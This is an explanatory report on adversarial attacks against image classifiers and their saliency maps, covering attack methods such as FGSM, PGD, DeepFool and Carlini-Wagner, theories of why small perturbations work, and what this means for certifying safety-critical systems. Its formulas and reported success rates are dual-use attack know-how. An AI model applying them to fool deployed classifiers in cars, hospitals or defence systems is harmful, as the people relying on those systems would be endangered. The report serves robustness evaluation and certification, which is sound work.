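# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and on their explanations, and what they mean for certifying safety-critical systems

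## What adversarial attacks, explanation maps and certification are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It might distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs, or harmless moles from melanomas. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the picture to make the program misclassify it. The change may be too faint for a person to see, or it may be a visible sticker that a person would ignore. A related kind of attack leaves the classification unchanged but distorts the explanation that comes with it, usually a heat map showing which parts of the picture influenced the classification.

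In 2013, two groups independently found effective ways of making such pictures, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary of the field. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) dealt with deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper reposted in 2017, dealt with handwritten digits and with malware hidden in PDF files. The basic idea dates back at least to 2004, when researchers showed that spam filters could be fooled.

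The problem matters most where a wrong answer can hurt someone and where an authority has to approve the system before it is used. Military analysts want classifiers to sort vehicles and buildings in aerial imagery, some of it radar or infrared. In cars, classifiers identify road signs. In aviation, a camera system might pick out a runway or another aircraft, and in hospitals software flags suspicious scans. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists driving and medical imaging among the applications at risk and gives altered traffic signs and imperceptibly altered X-rays as examples.

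### Pixels, scores and gradients

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so 150,528 numbers in all. That is a common input size for models trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, governed by weights that training has adjusted on labelled pictures, and ends with one score per class. A last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

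$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier answers with the first class.

The score depends on the pixels in a way too complicated to write out usefully, but close to any one picture a linear function approximates it well enough. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) writes this approximation as $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 3 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Back-propagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, finds all 150,528 entries in a single pass. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for a fixed set of pictures, but here the weights are fixed and the gradient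 describes how the score would change if the picture changed.

Attacks and explanation methods both start from this gradient. An attacker uses it to decide which pixels to change and in which direction. The simplest explanation method displays the size of each gradient entry as an image.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. The perturbation is the change added to the original. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a model assign a picture to a class they chose, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They tested AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, and showed a set of randomly chosen photographs that it had classified correctly. After changes a viewer could hardly detect, AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

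These perturbations reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were barely readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for the particular model brought its accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as strong. Testing a model with random disturbances therefore gives little idea of how it will behave under a deliberate attack.

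Any statement about robustness needs a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers measure it in three main ways:

| Budget | What it limits | Typical value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ norm | the change to any single pixel value | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 norm | the square root of the summed squared changes | 0.5 |
| Patch area | the share of the image the attacker controls | 2% |

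The first two values come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, which uses them for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, the ranking uses 4/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined change across all values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change all of them by a little over two steps each, or change a single value by half its range.

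In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change the image in any way, but only inside a small region. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, test square patches covering 1, 2 and 3% of a 224×224-pixel image. The 2% patch is about 32 pixels on a side. Patches are practical for attackers because they can print one and stick it on an object.

These numbers are research conventions. Croce and colleagues use thresholds small enough to keep the true label the same, and they describe robustness to changes within those thresholds as necessary but not sufficient. A model that withstands changes of up to 8/255 at every pixel may still fail against a sticker, which changes a few hundred pixels by much more than that.

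Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The top CIFAR-10 entry in an early version of the ranking, from March 2021, classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under attack at 8/255. The second figure is an upper bound on accuracy in the worst case. Computing the exact worst case is intractable for networks of useful size, so evaluators use the best attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the figure.

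### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer, as with the ostriches, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, calls the two "error-specific" and "error-generic". Which one matters depends on the use. Misreading a stop sign as almost anything else endangers a driver, while someone hiding a military vehicle may need the classifier to label it as a civilian one.

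In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers would have this much access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that studying this case tests a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and typically submits images and sees either the scores or only the final label. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The many cases in between are usually called grey-box. Biggio and colleagues already described such an attacker, who knows the type of classifier but not the trained model, and who trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that.

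The substitute is useful because an adversarial example made on one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small digit classifiers. Examples built against a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled one with 100 units 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. Because transfer varies this much, someone has to measure how much harder an attack becomes when a developer keeps a particular model secret.

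This report covers evasion attacks, which target a trained model in use. Poisoning, which is outside its scope, is tampering with the data or the model during training, sometimes to plant a backdoor that a particular pattern later triggers. Defending against poisoning depends on knowing where the data came from and who handled it.

### Explanation maps

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an array of scores in the shape of the image that indicate how much each pixel or region mattered to a prediction. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, note that people present explanation methods as a way to debug and trust models. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mention the hope that explanations might help satisfy regulatory requirements.

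In a safety-critical setting, an explanation map can give an analyst a reason to check a prediction, for example when a classifier reports a tank but the map highlights the treeline. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a belief that explanations give "a sense of security" because they bring a human into the decision. It also shows that a map might expose an attack, because an ordinary adversarial example, made only to change the prediction, can produce a map visibly different from the one for the original picture. The paper's experiments test whether this protection holds against an attacker who knows about the map.

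Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into four families, according to where the scores come from.

Input-gradient methods display the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and, for a colour image, keep the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The resulting map is quick to compute but often speckled. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation, another variant, discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives much cleaner maps.

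A class activation map is computed from the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer outputs coarse grids, each of which responds to a learned pattern, and the map is the sum of these grids, weighted by how much each contributes to the class. Because the grids are coarse, the map shows a region rather than individual pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients to get the weights, which extends the method to more kinds of network.

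Masking methods hide part of an image and measure how the classifier's score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of the image to find which ones the classification depended on. Later versions search for the smallest mask that makes the score drop sharply.

In the last family of methods, developers train a second network to predict the explanation map in one step, because searching for a good mask separately for every picture is slow. Once trained, this network produces maps without running the classifier. The user therefore sees a prediction of what influenced the classifier's output, and that prediction can be wrong.

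### Faithfulness and explanation robustness

An explanation map can fail in two separate ways. It may lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what the model used, or it may lack explanation robustness, meaning that it changes a great deal when the image barely changes.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put a number on each. For faithfulness, they disturb the picture $x$ by some amount $I$, use the map $\Phi$ to predict how far the model's output $f$ should move, and compare that with how far it did move:

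$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. For robustness they take the largest change in the map anywhere within a distance $r$ of the picture:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

An explanation map that is the same grey rectangle for every picture is perfectly robust, with a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but it is not at all faithful because it contains no information.

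An explanation can also be faithful without being robust. For example, a model might take only two pixels as input and use the value of the brighter one as its score. At values of 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient assigns all the importance to the first pixel, which is correct because a tiny change to the second doesn't affect the score. Swapping the two values changes each by 0.01, well within a budget of 8/255. The score is still 0.51, but the gradient now assigns all the importance to the second pixel, again correctly.

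The toy model also shows that instability in a map does not always come from the explanation method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) therefore separates the model's sensitivity from the explanation's. If the model really does rely on different features in two nearly identical pictures, a map that stayed the same would be misleading. Even so, Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved scores for both stability and faithfulness to the model.

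Whether a map is faithful also depends on the kind of change made to the image. By Yeh and colleagues' measure, the gradient is the best possible map for tiny changes to single pixels, while the best map for deleting pixels one at a time is obtained by masking. An approver who is told that a map is faithful should ask which kind of change the claim covers.

Some maps used in practice have a problem like the grey rectangle's. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation did not, even once nothing the network had learned was left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. A person might well be reassured by such a map because it outlines the object neatly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks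 for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version built on pictures containing several objects. The same paper points out that nobody knows what the correct map is, so the dispute can't be settled by checking against it. The narrower conclusion, that a plausible-looking map is weak evidence of faithfulness, still seems right to me despite this criticism.

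*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, still measures robustness by maximum sensitivity, but estimates that maximum by trying random disturbances. This can only underestimate the true maximum, and random noise does not represent an attacker well.

### Robustness certificates, certification and assurance cases

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a prediction, or an explanation, does not change under any perturbation in a stated set. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Xiang and colleagues' defence classifies 83.9% of ImageNet test images correctly without an attack. They can prove that the classification stays correct for 62.1% of the test images when a square patch covers 2% of the image, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed.

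The proof covers one image, one model and one set of perturbations, so it does not apply to a patch larger than the defender assumed. Checking that the answer is correct also requires the true label, which is available for test images but not for new ones. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual images seen in use.

Certification is official approval of a system for a particular use, given by an authority such as an aviation regulator or a defence ministry. The authority assesses the cameras, the surrounding software, the system's operators and what happens when the system fails. Researchers also use "certification" for their proof procedures, which involve no authority. A model can have certificates of this second kind for most of its test images without being approved for any use, and an authority can approve a system that has none.

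An assurance case often connects the two. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts from a claim, for instance that a scan-reading tool will not raise the number of missed tumours in hospitals where a radiologist also reads every scan. This claim is broken into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A robust accuracy figure or a set of certificates could support a claim about tampered images, provided the argument shows that the budget matches what a tamperer could do. If the case also relies on the radiologist using the explanation map to spot bad predictions, it needs evidence that the map is faithful, including under attack, and that radiologists do spot them.

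## Mathematical accounts of why small changes move predictions and explanations

A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can alter a classification because deep networks are too linear. Some researchers had at first suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

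### Small changes that add up

Suppose the score for a class is exactly linear, $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, so that each pixel value has a fixed weight. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ gets the largest increase by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by

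$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

A 224-pixel image has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value can change by up to 8/255, each change contributes only about 0.0003 on average, but together they contribute about 47. That is a large shift, since a lead of 5 over a single rival class already gives a softmax probability above 99%.

With random signs, most contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.12. The deliberate perturbation is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective, or 388 times for this image and 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. This is why Szegedy and colleagues' classifier tolerated heavy random noise but failed under much weaker perturbations computed for it. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", because a linear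 model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

They checked the argument on logistic regression, which is a linear model. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, but a perturbation of a quarter of the pixel range, which leaves the digits legible, raised the error to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. One step along the signs of the gradient made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training the same kind of network on randomly noisy digits hardly helped. It still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The argument also implies this result, because random noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score.

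*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but offered an alternative. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly by examining networks made of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a great many small regions. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and more of them than a path in a random direction did. If the linear explanation held literally, both images would lie in the same region.

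This rules out exact linearity, but the argument needs less than that. It still works if the gradient changes only moderately from region to region. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this happens in convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of the output decides the class. With high probability, the output has size at most $a$, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$. Its length therefore stays above $2C/3$. Following it for the whole distance moves the output by at least

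$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than $a$, so the output crosses zero and the class changes. For a typical image with $d$ values, the distance needed is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to a constant. For the 224-pixel image, that is roughly 1/388 of the image's own length as a vector.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument takes the weights as given. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose a reason why training produces such weights. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really predict the class, and that training for accuracy makes a model use these patterns, although people cannot see them and an attacker can easily change them.

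They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

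A non-robust feature in their sense meets the first condition but not the second.

In their theoretical model, the two classes are Gaussian distributions with opposite means. When the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. For example, one measurement might average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while another averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 500. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 + 25 = 26, and reducing the small measurement by 0.1 lowers the score to −24, which flips the prediction. A classifier that ignored the small measurement would resist this attack but would be right on only 84% of unaltered data, whereas one that used both would almost never be wrong on it.

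To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each image in a training set. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set would look mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. The researchers then trained a new model on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

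| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content always points to the wrong class, so a model that had learned to call dogs "cat" from their visible shape would get the real dogs wrong. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that also helps with ordinary images. This also explains why adversarial examples made for one model can fool another, since models trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples from the original model.

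Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial alternative explanation in the faint traces of visible features that the perturbations also contain. These traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-class version. They cannot easily explain the accuracy in the fixed-class version, where visible features favor a wrong answer.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single trained model rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples, or "bugs", exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with bugs and got test accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. They also measured how common bugs are by training four more copies of the attacked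 network from different random starts. If a perturbation hardly affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk. By a fairly loose threshold, 39.6% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 model were bugs at 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255, the usual research budget. At that budget, the patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues therefore account for nearly everything a standard attack finds on this benchmark. A random flip, crop, small rotation or colour change restored the right answer for about 86% of bugs, against 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

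It is less clear whether the patterns reflect anything real about the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on non-robust features alone, using four methods, three of which learn without labels. In the worst case, these features gave 0.307 of the accuracy obtained from natural CIFAR-10 images, while robust features gave 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly for training with labels. This narrows the claim about images but not the claim about classifiers, because classifiers usually learn from labels.

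Cleaning the data also seems unable to fix the problem. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by a robust model, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy was 42.2% against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%.

### Features that share neurons

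In more recent theory, researchers look for the cause inside the network. The last layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, must separate 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 numbers. It can do this by giving each class its own direction in a 512-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it also applies to features such as fur or wheels in earlier layers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that the overlap usually does little harm because an ordinary image contains only a few features at once. The interference between them is therefore small, and the network can learn a threshold that removes it.

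An attacker can make the interference large by changing many hidden features slightly, just as the linear argument describes for pixels. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap the direction for "wheel" by 0.1. A perturbation that raises each feature by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "wheel", which might be as much as a real wheel would add.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, where features share units, makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used toy networks that encode 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per unit, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

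Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In a linear network with an encoder $W_e$ and a direction $w_c$ for each class, the best perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

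Attacks found by following gradients matched this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave 0. The training data also determined how well attacks transferred between networks. Just 5% transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated, because each network arranged its classes differently, but 98% transferred when strong correlations forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

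The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a widely used kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. Shi and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these widths. If overlap in the last layer were the main cause of the vulnerability, widening the layer should have helped. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could measure sharing only indirectly, by how well a second network reconstructs the hidden activity. Another indirect measure, which Bereska and colleagues published in 2025, sometimes shows more features in use as robustness improves. Shi and colleagues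 conclude that nobody yet knows how much superposition contributes to it in deep networks generally.

### Why an explanation map can change by itself

The hidden patterns make explanation maps hard for people to interpret. In the Gaussian example, a gradient map gives the small measurement 500 times the importance of the large one. The map is faithful to the model, but it would mean nothing to a person who cannot see the small measurement. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the model relies on such patterns.

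A map can also be unstable when the prediction is not. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.001 \sin(1000\, x_2)$$

Its gradient is $(1, \cos(1000\,x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the two inputs look equally important and raising either one raises the output. After a step of $\pi/1000$ in $x_2$, about 0.003, the gradient is $(1, -1)$, but the output is the same at both ends of the step and differs by no more than 0.001 in between. A map of absolute values would hide the change of sign, but it would still change halfway through the step, where the second component is zero. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is about ten times the full step.

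Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a bound on this effect in neural networks. All the images that get the same score for the winning class form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. An attacker who wants to leave the score alone has to move along the surface. The direction of the gradient then changes only as far as the surface bends. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

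$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient map divided by its length, so the bound applies to the relative importance of pixels and not to the overall strength of the map. The maximal curvature $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is the fastest rate per unit of distance at which the perpendicular turns anywhere on the surface near $p$. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images that stays on the surface. On a folded surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look identical may have very different maps.

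The last two terms describe the network. The theorem replaces each ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve is to the ReLU and the sharper its bend. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof shows that the network's second derivatives grow at most in proportion to $\beta$, which limits the curvature as long as the gradient does not become too small. Adding up the turning along the path then gives the bound.

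In the two-variable example, the surface is a wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and a maximum curvature of 1,000. The path along it is about 0.0038 long, so the bound on the change in the normalised map is 3.8. The actual change is 1.4.

Because the bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network while the original makes the prediction. This made maps harder to manipulate in their experiments, but the map describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the image.

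Two papers apply the same reasoning to training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies a single layer $H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, whose gradient is $H'(\langle w, x \rangle)\,w$. The map's stability depends on the largest second derivative of $H$ and on the size of the weights, which is a reason to train smoother networks rather than develop new explanation methods. But this gradient always points along $w$, so changing the image can alter the gradient's length but not the relative importance of the pixels. The single-layer analysis therefore leaves out the effect that Dombrowski and colleagues bound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights to its curvature with respect to the image, which implies that ordinary training choices affect how easily an attacker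 can change the maps. The derivation neglects a term that contains the network's second derivatives. Because these derivatives make the gradient change direction, the result seems to constrain the gradient's size more directly than its direction.

### The size of the gradient and how fast it turns

A prediction is vulnerable when the gradient is large, and a gradient map is vulnerable when the gradient turns quickly. The linear score and the two-variable function show that either can happen without the other:

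| | Linear score, 150,528 inputs | Two-variable function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient | 3.9 everywhere | 1 to 1.4 |
| Largest change in output at 8/255 | 47 | 0.03 |
| Largest turn of the gradient at 8/255 | none | 90° |

An approver therefore can't use evidence about how robust predictions are as evidence about how robust explanations are, or the reverse. Even a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction wouldn't rule out one that turns the explanation map by a right angle.

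The two are still connected, because the curvature of an equal-output surface is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. A defence that shortens the gradient without changing the second derivatives protects the prediction but makes the surface bend more sharply, so the normalised map becomes less stable. Rapid turning can also contribute to attacks on predictions. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs occur where the loss, the quantity that training minimises, changes sharply. A training method that favours flatter loss cut their share at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the patterns the model had learned were still as easy to manipulate.

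### What the results assume about the network

The weight of 0.01 in the linear example is only an illustration. In a deployed network, the gradient differs from image to image and must be measured. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next, and smooth units instead of ReLUs. Training changes the weights, and adversarial training changes them specifically to resist perturbations, so the theorem cannot show that a particular trained model is vulnerable.

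Theories about features also make assumptions about the data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that standard training learns mainly non-robust features and that adversarial training suppresses them, but the proof is for images constructed from sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. The relabelling experiments used small photographs and a simplified ImageNet, so they cannot establish how much a classifier for radar or infrared images relies on similar patterns. Stevinson and colleagues' formula requires a linear network with known features, but the features in the middle layers of a deployed network are usually unknown.

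For a network with ordinary ReLUs, the curvature theorem gives no finite bound, because the surface has kinks. Even with softplus units, $C$ grows with the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. Sixteen layers with weight matrices of size 10 would give a product of $10^{16}$. At this scale, the bound would be above 2 for any two images that differ by a single step in one pixel value. Such a bound is uninformative, because two maps of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2. The theorem also assumes that the attacker keeps the score exactly constant. A real attacker usually needs to preserve only the label, which leaves many more images to choose from.

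## Experiments that alter the digital image to change the prediction

Mathematical bounds for deep networks are often too loose to predict how a particular trained model will behave, so researchers attack the model and measure its robust accuracy. In these experiments, a program writes the altered pixel values directly into the image file, so no camera, printer or weather affects them before they reach the model.

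The main attacks date from 2014 to 2020. The networks they first fooled are long out of date, but evaluators still run the same attacks or close variants on models from 2025 and 2026.

### One gradient step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a direct application of their linear argument. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

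$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the true class. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 0.1, on pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. It assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

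Single-step attacks such as FGSM are quick but make poor use of a larger perturbation budget. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the classifier's behavior far from that image.

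Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that this works better than one large step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made PGD the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

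The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. After each step, the operator $\Pi$ replaces the image with the nearest one within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step takes it to 110, the operator sets it back to 108.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist adversarial attacks, then attacked it at a budget of 8/255. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

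Running PGD for twenty steps, or even a thousand, does not guarantee finding the worst image in the budget. To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. The evidence supports this for their networks, although an isolated and much worse image could still exist. Small differences between runs also add up over a test set. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps but 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

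### The smallest change that works

An attack with a fixed budget gives a yes or no for each image. Other attacks measure how far the image is from the nearest one that the model classifies differently:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the model assigns } x+\delta \text{ to a different class}$$

This distance is useful to an approver who doesn't know how much a real attacker could alter an image, because the distances for a whole test set show how accuracy falls as larger alterations are allowed.

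DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2016), treats the classifier as linear near the image to estimate the smallest change that would switch the predicted class. If the predicted class scores 5 more than another class, and the gradient of that difference has length 10, a linear model would switch classes after a change of length 5/10 = 0.5. DeepFool makes this change for the class that needs the smallest one, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the prediction switches. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was about 0.2% of the length of the image, treated as a vector, compared with nearly 5% for FGSM.

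Carlini and Wagner turned the search into an ordinary minimisation problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016):

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, g(x+\delta)$$

The function $g$ is positive when the model does not predict the attacker's target class, and zero when it does. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed, and the attacker looks for the smallest $c$ that works. The method is much slower than FGSM, which was designed for speed rather than closeness to the original image, as Carlini and Wagner point out.

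Carlini and Wagner tested their attack against defensive distillation, a leading defence for classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 images. The defence trains a second network on the class probabilities produced by a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut an earlier attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, with or without the defence.

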